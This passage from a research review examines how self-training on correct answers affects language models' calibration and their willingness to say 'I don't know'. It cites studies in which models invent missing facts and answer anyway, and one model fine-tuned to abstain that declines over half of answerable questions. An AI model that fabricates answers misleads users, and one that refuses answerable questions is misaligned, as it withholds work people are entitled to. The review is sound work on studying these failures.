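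As a model improves, the questions it still fails to answer are increasingly the hardest ones, on which it should perhaps abstain more often than before. The ratio could therefore hold steady even as the model becomes more reluctant to decline. Tracking a fixed set of questions that stay unsolved in every round would avoid this problem, and *Phantom Gains* suggests there would be plenty of them.

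Unanswerable questions need a separate count, because even a better model should decline them. Declining them more often doesn't have to reduce accuracy on answerable questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a small model with reinforcement learning to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. During training, the model declined those questions more often and became more accurate on answerable ones.

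All of these measures depend on recognizing a non-answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that 12.7 percent of replies in its main test declined in the first sentence and another 7.7 percent declined only later. For three model families, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly every abstention came after the first sentence. A program that read only first sentences would miss more than a third of the non-answers overall. It could also report a decline between rounds when the abstentions had only moved later in the reply.

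## Do models grow more overconfident over repeated rounds?

Models sometimes grow more overconfident over repeated rounds of self-training, but results vary widely between models and tests. Overconfidence also grows in loops without a correctness filter, so when it grows in a filtered loop, the filter is not necessarily the cause.

### Two ways to score confidence

In the earlier example of expected calibration error (ECE), 40 of the 50 answers at 90 percent confidence and 30 of the 50 at 60 percent confidence were right, so the ECE was 0.05.

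Another common score is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The example has 70 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 40 × 20 = 800 pairs, and the two are tied in 40 × 10 + 30 × 20 = 1,000. The AUROC is (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62.

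AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, while ECE depends on their values. In the table, the 100 answers stay the same and only the confidence attached to each group changes.

| Confidence in the group with 80% right | Confidence in the group with 60% right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |

If the model reports 99 percent confidence for the more accurate group and 95 percent for the other, it is badly overconfident, but its AUROC is unchanged because the more accurate group still has the higher score. If it reports 70 percent for every answer, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC falls to chance.

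Developers can often correct general overconfidence after training. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the model's internal scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It generally can't fix the problem when a model assigns as much confidence to its wrong answers as to its right ones.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that ECE can also improve simply because accuracy rises. If a model always reports 95 percent confidence, its ECE falls from 0.35 to 0.15 when its accuracy rises from 60 to 80 percent. And ECE counts underconfidence as well as overconfidence, so a rise in ECE doesn't by itself show which has grown.

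### Three rounds of STaR

The most direct test of a filtered loop is in *EpiCaR*, where the researchers ran three rounds of STaR on MATH with six models. After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and calculated its confidence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

$$c=\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}.$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, its confidence is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The paper's general description of STaR includes rationalization, but its account of the experiment mentions only the correctness filter, so the experiment may not have used hints.

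EpiCaR argues that training only on successes makes a model overconfident because the model never sees a wrong answer marked as wrong. The paper says that STaR "consistently incurs a calibration cost". The table shows the paper's results on MATH, with its own method, also called EpiCaR, in the last column of each group.

| Model | ECE before | ECE, STaR | ECE, EpiCaR | AUROC before | AUROC, STaR | AUROC, EpiCaR |
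|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.525 | 0.491 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.555 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.408 | 0.430 | 0.637 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.676 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.727 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

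These figures don't support the word "consistently". STaR raised ECE in three models and lowered it in three, and only the rise for Qwen-3-4B, from 0.093 to 0.273, was large. The average change across the other five was almost zero. AUROC rose in four of the six, including Qwen-3-4B, whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better even though its calibration got much worse.

On GSM8K, which none of the models trained on, STaR improved Qwen-3-4B's ECE from 0.364 to 0.099. The model already got about 85 percent of those problems right. Overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of wrong answers, about 0.15 here, so most of the original 0.364 must have come from underconfidence. A general rise in confidence would explain both results, since it would improve calibration on easy problems, where the model had been underconfident, and worsen it on the harder MATH problems.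 The published tables don't include average confidence, so this is only a plausible reading.

The result can also depend on how confidence is measured. In a separate test on a 500-problem subset of MATH, the researchers sampled ten solutions per problem and used the share that agreed as the confidence score. By this measure, STaR worsened Qwen-3-8B's ECE from 0.079 to 0.126, whereas the yes-or-no check had shown a small improvement.

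They also report that, for Llama-3-8B, the AUROC of STaR's majority votes fell from 0.79 with five samples to 0.74 with 30. They take this as a sign that training on successes makes a model's errors more alike. But the untrained model's AUROC also fell, from 0.75 to 0.72, and STaR's was higher at every sample size.

All of these figures come from before the first round or after the last, so they can't show whether overconfidence grew from round to round.

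### Using wrong answers to teach self-evaluation

EpiCaR still trains the model to imitate only correct solutions, but it uses the incorrect ones for a second task. Each round works as follows.

1. Sample several solutions to each problem.
2. Put the correct solutions in a reasoning set, as STaR does.
3. Pair every solution with the question of whether its answer is correct. Label the correct ones "yes" and the wrong ones "no", and put them all in a self-evaluation set.
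4. Mix the two sets and fine-tune the latest model on them.

A question that the model never solves therefore stays in the training data. If the model produced 100 solutions to a question and all were wrong, the ordinary filter would keep none of them, while EpiCaR would keep all 100, labelled "no".

The method doesn't preserve honest non-answers, though. If the model would stop without a final answer, the decoder inserts "So, the answer is" and makes it continue. The researchers added this step so that formatting errors wouldn't cause sound solutions to be labeled "no". Without it, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on MATH fell from about 14 to 3 percent. But the step also forces an answer from a model that would have declined, and the model can then express doubt only when asked to check that answer.

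EpiCaR had a higher AUROC than STaR for all six models on both MATH and GSM8K. Its effect on ECE was less reliable. On MATH, its ECE was lower than STaR's for four models but much higher for Qwen-3-1.7B (0.297 compared with 0.124). On GSM8K, its ECE was higher than STaR's for four of the six models, including Qwen-3-8B (0.364 compared with 0.215). Qwen-3-8B got about 89 percent of answers correct, so most of its calibration error must be underconfidence.

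The researchers suggest that a model trained on the yes-or-no labels learns to rank its answers but not how high its confidence should be. The Qwen-3-1.7B result fits this, because temperature scaling lowered the model's ECE from 0.297 to 0.079.

Llama-3-1B's result is harder to explain. The researchers say the model produced too few correct solutions to learn from. But it got only 3.3 percent of the MATH test problems right, so always replying "no" would have given it an ECE of about 0.03. Its actual ECE of 0.871 means it remained confident in nearly all its wrong answers, even though "no" should have been by far the most common label in its training data.

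*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a later method that uses a similar division. The model is trained to state its confidence on all responses, but to imitate the reasoning and answers of only the correct ones. The confidence targets combine whether the response is correct with how often the model solves the question, so they aren't limited to yes or no.

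### Overconfidence from revising answers

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found growing overconfidence in a different kind of loop. In most of their experiments a round involved no training at all. The model answered a multiple-choice question from MMLU, wrote feedback on its own answer, and used the feedback to revise it. They tested three approaches:

- **Basic prompting** asked for an answer directly.
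- **Chain-of-thought prompting** had the model write out its reasoning before answering.
- **Fine-tuning** first trained the model on an existing set of self-correction examples, then had it revise its answers in the same way.

The study describes no correctness filter in the revision loop for any of the three, so it can't show how a filter affects confidence. It does show that confidence can drift away from accuracy when a model repeatedly works from its own output.

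Huang and colleagues report that expected calibration error (ECE) generally rose with further revisions, although they give the round-by-round values only in charts. By the fifth round, high-confidence answers were correct less often than at the start. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a much higher ECE than Llama-2-7B at the start, and it stayed high throughout. Writing out the reasoning tended to lower ECE, particularly for Llama-2. Fine-tuning improved Llama-2's calibration but worsened the DeepSeek model's, perhaps because the borrowed examples didn't suit a model that already reasoned at length.

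They then tried recalibrating with a form of temperature scaling at three different points. Doing it once, after all the revisions, gave the lowest ECE. Doing it only at the start, or after every revision, left ECE relatively high. For Llama-2 it ended up substantially higher than with no recalibration. Huang and colleagues suggest that later revisions shift the model's confidence again and undo the correction. (Their abstract instead recommends recalibrating every round, which contradicts their results and conclusion.)

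### Five rounds of training without a filter

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) studied a loop that does retrain the model. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B gave one short answer to each of 3,000 trivia questions and was then trained on all 3,000 answers. The answers weren't filtered for correctness, so the training set included wrong answers as well as right ones. The prompt also allowed the model to express uncertainty, and any honest non-answers would have been included too, though the study didn't count them.

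The researchers tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions and took its confidence from the probability of the option it chose. At the start it got 57 percent right with an average confidence of 96 percent, so its raw expected calibration error (ECE) had little room to rise and increased by only 0.015 over the five rounds. For a more sensitive measure, they used temperature scaling to match the starting model's confidence to its accuracy. They then kept that scaling fixed and measured what they call drift, which is how far average confidence later rose above accuracy.

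After five rounds, drift was +0.049, or about five percentage points of extra confidence. Accuracy (0.573 to 0.567) and AUROC (0.711 to 0.704) barely changed overall, but accuracy fell from 87 to 80 percent on the 20 percent of questions where the model was most confident.

This drift isn't inevitable. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected change is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\nabla\log p(y)\right]=\nabla\sum_y p(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

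The earlier worked question shows why. Its replies were 30 percent correct, 50 percent wrong and 20 percent honest non-answers. Training on all of them changes the three internal scores by

$$0.3\,(0.7,-0.5,-0.2)+0.5\,(-0.3,0.5,-0.2)+0.2\,(-0.3,-0.5,0.8)=(0,0,0).$$

Training on each kind of reply makes that kind more likely and the other two less likely, and these effects cancel out on average. Any one round will still move the model a little by chance, but not in a consistent direction.

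Sumit and colleagues identified two features of their loop that break this balance. The loop trained on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards the particular answer it happened to sample. It also used truncated sampling, which drops the least likely words at each step. When one word had a probability of at least 95 percent, the model always chose it. This happened at 73 percent of steps in the starting model and 90 percent after five rounds, so truncation had a larger effect as the model became more certain.

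The table shows the results of changing these features. The entropy figures cover the answers the model generated for training, and 100 percent means its uncertainty stayed constant.

| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round | Drift after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: two passes, truncated sampling | 79.5% | +0.049 |
| No truncation (one run) | 85.6% | +0.026 |
| One pass over all the answers | 94.4% | −0.017 |
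| Two passes over a random half of the answers | 88.1% | −0.003 |
| One pass and no truncation (one run) | 100.3% | −0.073 |

Sumit and colleagues conclude that repetition caused most of the drift and truncation caused the rest. The entropy results support this, because one pass over all the answers kept more entropy than two passes over half of them, with the same number of training steps. The drift results are less clear, since drift disappeared in both setups and the cause could be the total amount of training rather than seeing the same answer twice. Stable entropy also doesn't guarantee stable calibration. With one pass and no truncation, entropy stayed flat but the model became underconfident.

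They could also recalibrate the model without an answer key, by choosing a temperature each round that restored the average uncertainty of the calibrated starting model. In the standard loop, ECE was 0.090 with either the new temperature or the original one. Recalibration helped much more in versions that had drifted further. When reference answers replaced half of the model's own, for example, drift reached −0.190, and recalibration lowered ECE from 0.192 to 0.074.

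### How much does the filter add?

None of these studies ran the same reasoning loop with and without a correctness filter, so we can't measure how much the filter contributes to overconfidence. Subtracting the unfiltered drift of 0.049 from the changes under STaR wouldn't isolate the filter's effect, because the studies used different models, tests and measures of confidence. The unfiltered results do show that overconfidence can rise moderately without a filter. Most of the changes in ECE under STaR were smaller than the unfiltered drift.

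The filter should still have some effect, because it keeps only the correct replies and so leaves only the first term in the sum above. This pushes the model towards correct answers even when it trains on each one once and samples without truncation. It need not make the model overconfident on the questions it trains on, because accuracy rises along with confidence. But the extra confidence could spread to questions the model still can't solve.

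The filter may also favor answers the model was already confident about. Whenever AUROC is above 0.5, correct answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so selecting for correctness partly selects for confidence. In a single run, Sumit and colleagues selected directly for confidence by keeping the half of the answers on which the model was most confident. Drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. But adding the reference answers, which were all correct and did not come from the model, made the model underconfident. Correct training answers therefore don't necessarily cause overconfidence, and it may matter more whether the model already found those answers likely.

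Two studies of reinforcement learning found that training only on successes makes a model's output less varied. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared GRPO, which also learns from wrong answers, with a version of rejection sampling that uses only correct ones. Entropy fell much faster with correct answers alone. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy fell most steeply when training left out responses that scored below their group's average. Neither result shows that the models became overconfident, since a model can justifiably become more certain as it becomes more accurate.

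Including wrong answers in training doesn't necessarily prevent overconfidence. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, and its average confidence on the 2024 AIME problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, measured as ECE restricted to groups where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They argue that rewarding only correctness leads a model to put all its probability on a single correct response. The reward allows this narrowing but doesn't require it, because spreading the probability over several correct responses would earn the same expected reward.

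Cacioli (2026) comes closest to a comparison with and without the filter. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, he trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state its confidence. He drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5 percent for none to 95 percent for all ten. He then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, together with that target.

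The original plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was correct. This removed 893 questions, which held nearly all the low-confidence targets. The trained model gave near-maximum confidence on 98 percent of test questions, and its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509. With the removed questions put back, AUROC rose to 0.774, and the model gave a confidence of 5 percent about half the time. The filter was meant to keep wrong training answers from lowering accuracy, but accuracy fell by about 7.5 points with or without it.

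Cacioli decided to remove the filter only after seeing the first result, and he tested just one model. The unfiltered training set was also almost twice as large, although a control with the same answers and randomly shuffled confidence targets showed no improvement. The experiment trained stated confidence rather than reasoning, so it doesn't measure what STaR does, but it gives fairly direct evidence that a model can't learn when to state low confidence if a filter has removed the questions it gets wrong.

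## Do models trained on correct answers stop abstaining on unanswerable questions?

Models trained only on questions with definite answers can almost stop abstaining, even when the prompt invites them to reply "I don't know". The clearest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where rewarding correct answers works much like filtering for them. One non-exhaustive search found no test that measured abstention before and after rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so we have to infer how far the reinforcement-learning results apply to it.

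### Reinforcement learning on solvable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on DeepScaleR, about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with known answers. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reply's reward with a second network's prediction of it. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0.

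They tested the models before and after training on three sets of unanswerable questions:

- **UMWP** supplied 600 mathematics word problems that people had labelled as unanswerable.
- **SelfAware** supplied 1,032 factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?"
- **SUM** supplied 246 competition problems that a language model had altered to make them unanswerable, and that people had then checked.

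Abstention fell in all four models. On UMWP, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30 percent of questions before training and 8 percent after. Qwen2.5-7B ended at 1 percent on all three sets, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 0 or 1 percent. Even before training, the models abstained on at most about 20 percent of questions on average across the three sets.

None of the problems in this training run was deliberately unanswerable, so the loss of abstention had to come from generalization. The models started giving definite answers to questions that gave them no training signal, which we could not tell from the formula in the earlier worked example.

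In one of the altered problems, consecutive positive integers are written on a blackboard and someone erases one. The task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. In the original, the integers start with 1, but the altered version omits this, so more than one answer is possible. The trained model assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37.

Shi and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention only if it gave exactly "I don't know" in the place reserved for the final answer, so a reply that instead explained what was missing would not have counted. This rule probably lowered the measured abstention rate more before training than after it, because training also teaches a model to use the answer format. If so, abstention fell by more than they measured.

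### Replacing a tenth of the training problems

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable versions written by o3-mini, an OpenAI model. To make a problem unanswerable, o3-mini could delete or blur a key fact, add an impossible condition, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. For these problems, "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any other reply earned 0. The table shows how often each model abstained after ordinary training and after training with the replacements.

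| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems than the others. Its average abstention rate reached about 90 percent when they made up 30 percent of the data. Replacing only 1 percent of the problems with unanswerable ones had little effect on any model's abstention rate.

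The reward helps explain why the share matters so much. Suppose a model cannot tell which problems are unanswerable. Let $u$ be the share that are, and $p$ the chance that the model's answer is right if the problem is answerable. Declining earns $u$ on average and answering earns $(1-u)p$, so declining pays better when

$$p < \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

When 1 percent of problems are unanswerable, declining is better than answering only if the model's chance of being right is below about 1 percent. The threshold rises to 11 percent when 10 percent of problems are unanswerable, and to 43 percent when 30 percent are. When half are unanswerable, declining is at least as good as answering, however likely the model is to be right. A model that learns to spot the missing fact avoids this trade-off, but one that can't will start to decline difficult problems that have answers.

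Replacing 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 90 to 88 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, from 90 to 85 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 83 to 79 for Llama, with no change for the smallest model. On problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, accuracy fell by three to ten points. The smallest model lost the most there, although it had barely learned to abstain. These figures are averages over eight runs, but they are uncertain because the test has only 40 problems. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy across the answerable tests fell from about 55 to 45 percent, and Llama's from 36 to 25.

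Some of these losses may come from flaws in the data. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems and judged that about 87 percent of those o3-mini produced were made correctly. If some of the rest still had answers, the reward taught the model to decline problems it could have solved.

Shi and colleagues interpret the SelfAware result as a sign that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The test can't establish this. It contained only unanswerable factual questions, so a model that declined every factual question would score 100 percent. The math results are more convincing. Qwen2.5-7B still got 88 percent of GSM8K right, so it can't have declined more than 12 percent of those questions.

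### Does the result carry over to a correctness filter?

If each method takes one small step on fresh samples, training on only correct answers moves the model in the same direction, on average, as reinforcement learning with a baseline. The correctness filter is therefore not necessarily gentler on non-answers, even though it trains only on successes while reinforcement learning with a baseline also directly lowers the probability of replies that score below average.

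We can check this with the earlier question, where 30 percent of replies were correct, 50 percent wrong and 20 percent honest non-answers. The average reward is 0.3. After subtracting it, a correct reply scores 0.7, and a wrong answer or a non-answer scores −0.3. The average change in the three internal scores is then

$$0.3(0.7)(0.7,-0.5,-0.2)+0.5(-0.3)(-0.3,0.5,-0.2)+0.2(-0.3)(-0.3,-0.5,0.8)=(0.21,-0.15,-0.06),$$

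which is exactly what the filter gave. The baseline takes the same amount from every reply to a question, and training equally on all of a model's own replies cancels out on average, as it did in the unfiltered loop. This also holds for effects on other questions, including unanswerable ones. GRPO's division by the spread of the rewards changes how much weight each question gets, but not the direction for a single question.

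The two methods diverge after that first step. A filtered run usually makes several passes over a fixed batch of correct replies, while reinforcement learning keeps sampling new replies. A developer using a filter may also stop after one round, restart from the original model, or mix in general data. Any of these choices could make the loss of abstention milder than in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

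*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* compares rejection sampling with GRPO, although it measures accuracy and not abstention. Rejection sampling with four responses per problem raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three mathematics tests from 23.6 to 52.3 percent, and GRPO raised it to 56.3. A refined version of rejection sampling, which corrects for training on replies from a slightly older model and limits the size of each update, reached 56.1. As noted earlier, the model's output also lost variety faster when it trained on correct answers alone. If that loss includes uncommon replies such as non-answers, filtering for correct answers could remove them at least as fast as reinforcement learning does.

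The same experiments included a simple form of reinforcement learning that gave each wrong response a reward of −1 and had no baseline. It worked much better after the researchers removed problems on which every sampled response was wrong. They suggest that these problems had been adding noisy and misleading signals. Ignoring such problems, as the correctness filter and GRPO do, can therefore improve accuracy, even though "I don't know" would often be an honest reply to them.

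A correctness filter therefore probably also reduces abstention on unanswerable questions, but we don't know by how much.

### Reasoning models on twenty datasets

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers many more kinds of unanswerable question. It combines 20 datasets and more than 35,000 questions that call for a non-answer. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on events after the model's training. Others are subjective, unclear, or missing necessary context. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything from existing test questions except the final sentence or so that posed the question.

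A language model judged whether each reply was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time. The main measure is recall, which is how often the tested model abstained when a question called for it. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from.

| Model | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 66% | 78% |
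| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, made from it | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 71% | 75% |
| s1.1 32B, made from it | 43% | 80% |

Recall fell by 20 percentage points in one pair and 28 in the other. The average drop, which Kirichenko and colleagues report as 24 percent, is 24 percentage points, or roughly a third of the original rate. Recall also fell on mathematics and science questions, the fields reasoning models are trained on most.

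OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had a recall of 66 percent and an accuracy of 80 percent, so good reasoning doesn't have to come with a low abstention rate. OpenAI has not released a version of o1 without the reasoning training, so we can't tell whether o1 would have abstained more without it. Model size made little difference for Llama 3.1, which scored 66, 64 and 68 percent at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

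Some of the drop may come from longer reasoning rather than from the training data. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the same s1.1 model reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but it abstained less on UMWP and no more often on the altered GSM8K questions. Results for o1 showed no clear trend, with recall on the altered science questions at 63 percent for low reasoning effort, 78 for medium and 60 for high.

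The test procedure could also have encouraged definite answers. The researchers stopped the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and began the reply with a "Final Answer" heading. One question was about how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is three metres above the ground, but the ladder's length had been removed. The model repeatedly wrote that the length was missing, tried various lengths to see whether any led to one of the four options, and finally chose 6√2. The heading may have contributed to that choice, although the model was already working backwards from the options.

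### How developers filtered the two models' training data

The two reasoning models learned from another model's outputs, so neither was self-trained. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), DeepSeek trained its distilled Qwen and Llama models on the same 800,000 or so examples it used for R1, most of which had passed a correctness filter. Comparing R1 Distill Llama 70B with the Llama model it was fine-tuned from is therefore fairly close to a test of filtered data, but the fine-tuning also gave Llama a new style and much longer reasoning, and either could have lowered its abstention rate.

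The training data for s1.1 was not filtered for correctness. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini, and deliberately kept incorrect solutions to capture the reasoning process. Their grader judged 53.6 percent of the solutions correct in the first version of the set and 63.0 percent in the follow-up, s1K-1.1. Although more than a third of the follow-up solutions failed this check, abstention fell more in s1.1 than in R1 Distill. A training set can evidently reduce abstention even if it includes many wrong answers. It may matter more that nearly all its examples end in a definite answer.

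The choice of questions may have made the loss worse. Muennighoff and colleagues took 384 questions directly from datasets they trusted. They chose the rest from problems that neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Qwen2.5-32B had solved, and trained Qwen2.5-32B on the full set. Most of the data therefore gave the model reasoning that led to an answer on questions it had failed, much as STaR's hinted rationales do. This could explain why so few examples had such a large effect, but nobody appears to have tested it.

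*DeepSeek-R1* comes close to testing the effect of R1's filtering stage, because it gives scores for several intermediate versions on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The version before the 800,000-example fine-tuning got 28.2 percent right, the version after it got 24.9 percent, and the final model got 30.1 percent. The paper gives only the share of correct answers, so the fall to 24.9 percent could reflect more wrong answers or more honest non-answers.

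### Abstention after each stage of training

Tülu 3 is a family of models built on Llama 3.1, and its developers released a version from each training stage. The first stage is fine-tuning on example replies. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), teaches the model to favour the better of two replies. The third is reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. The table gives the averages Kirichenko and colleagues found.

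| Stage | 8B: abstention recall | 8B: accuracy | 70B: abstention recall | 70B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

DPO raised abstention by ten points in both models, and fine-tuning raised it by eight in the larger one. Reinforcement learning, the final stage, lowered it by only one or two points. This drop seems much smaller than the one Shi and colleagues found, but accuracy also hardly changed in that stage, so the training may have been too light to affect either measure much.

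The averages don't show that abstention fell on questions with missing context, like the one about Maria's pencils. The 8B model ended up abstaining on these questions less often than the base model, with a sharp drop during the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few such questions. If so, ordinary fine-tuning can reduce this kind of abstention before the model is rewarded for correct answers.

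In another test, a longer system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before the user's question) told the models to reply "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient, and to query unclear questions and false assumptions. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with little increase in unnecessary abstention, so the reasoning models had not completely lost the ability to decline.

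This seems at odds with the near-zero rates found by Shi and colleagues, who also told the models they could abstain. But the sentence saying so apparently also appeared in the training prompts, where abstaining never earned a reward. The models may have learned to ignore that sentence, while a new and more detailed instruction could still have worked.

### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

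The ladder example suggests that a model can notice missing information and still give an answer. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this in five reasoning models, three of DeepSeek's distilled models and two Qwen3 models. They instructed the models in the prompt not to add assumptions, and to reply "I don't know" with a reason if a problem lacked information.

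They sorted the replies to unanswerable problems into three types: the model abstained correctly, invented the missing information and answered, or kept reasoning until it ran out of space. They call the last type "cognitive fixation". The table gives the results for three of the models on 284 problems from SUM.

| Model | Abstained | Invented an answer | Ran out of space |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
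| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |

When the models failed to abstain, they often wrote that something was missing, went back over the problem, and never reached a conclusion. Most of these failures were not confident wrong answers, so a low abstention rate doesn't by itself mean a high rate of invented answers.

The distilled models did much better on the simpler UMWP problems, abstaining on 31 to 50 percent. They had learned from DeepSeek's filtered data, so training on correct answers doesn't always reduce abstention to near zero. These rates are only roughly comparable to the 0 to 8 percent that Shi and colleagues found, because the models and prompts were different.

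To find out whether the models had recognized that a problem was unanswerable, Liu and colleagues interrupted their reasoning at many points and asked for an answer. The models correctly said "I don't know" at least once on more than half of the problems where they had run out of space, and on a smaller but still notable share of those where they had invented an answer.

Interrupting a model many times also gives it many chances to write "I don't know" by accident. If it did so at random 5 percent of the time, 20 interruptions would produce at least one such reply in 64 percent of cases. As a further check, Liu and colleagues asked the models to explain why each problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were often correct. Correct explanations are better evidence because the model has to find the right flaw, but the request itself reveals that there is a flaw to find.

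They then tested whether the models internally recognized unanswerable problems. For each model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and was mostly above 80 percent by the end, so the networks did contain information about whether a problem was answerable. However, the probes may partly have detected what the model had just written, since a sentence such as "the problem doesn't give the length" also affects the internal activity.

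On the problems where the models failed to abstain, they answered "I don't know" at fewer of the interruptions and with less confidence. "Knowingly" may therefore be too strong for some of these errors, where the model seems to have had a weak sign that something was wrong and carried on.

When the probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, Liu and colleagues inserted a strict instruction not to guess, and could end the reasoning early. Abstention on SUM rose from 16.9 to 60.9 percent for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while accuracy on answerable problems fell by only about one point. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, abstention rose from 21.1 to 73.9 percent, and accuracy fell by about 2.5 points. Because they did not retrain the models, much of the failure must lie in how the models act on what they detect.

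Ending the reasoning early without the instruction raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's correct abstentions from 21.1 to 43.5 percent, but it also raised invented answers from 25.0 to 35.2 percent. Forced endings like those in *AbstentionBench* could therefore turn unfinished reasoning into either a correct abstention or an invented answer.

The study did not test the models before their reasoning training, so it can't show that training on correct answers caused the failures. It does show that a model can fail to abstain even when it has some of the information it needs to do so.

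### Newer models

The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores do not describe the best systems of late 2026. More recent evidence suggests that abstention still does not improve reliably with general ability. *Abstain-R1*, from April 2026, reports that larger models and models tuned with reinforcement learning did not get steadily better at abstaining, and that stronger general reasoning models were not consistently better on unanswerable questions.

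*DeclineCraft* (October 2026) tests models on questions where they can use retrieved documents as well as their own knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, abstained on 87.7 percent of the questions where it should have and attempted 78.7 percent of the answerable ones. A widely used model can therefore abstain often, at least on this kind of question.

The second figure matters because a model can raise its abstention rate by declining more questions of all kinds. On the same benchmark, Trust-Align, a three-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to abstain, scored 89.3 percent on correct abstention, up from 35.7 percent before the fine-tuning. But it attempted only 43.6 percent of the answerable questions, and its accuracy fell from 49.1 to 22.7 percent.

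A brief search found no comparable scores for the leading models of autumn 2026. Whether their developers have solved the problem is therefore unknown.

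## How can honest non-answers be kept in the training data?

The correctness filter gives both a wrong answer and "I don't know" a score of zero, so a guess never scores lower than declining and sometimes scores higher. To keep honest non-answers, a developer has to change the scoring so that some guesses score lower than declining, or change the training examples so that the model declines in some of them.

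### The price of a wrong answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a non-answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p-c(1-p)$ on average. This is more than zero only if

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

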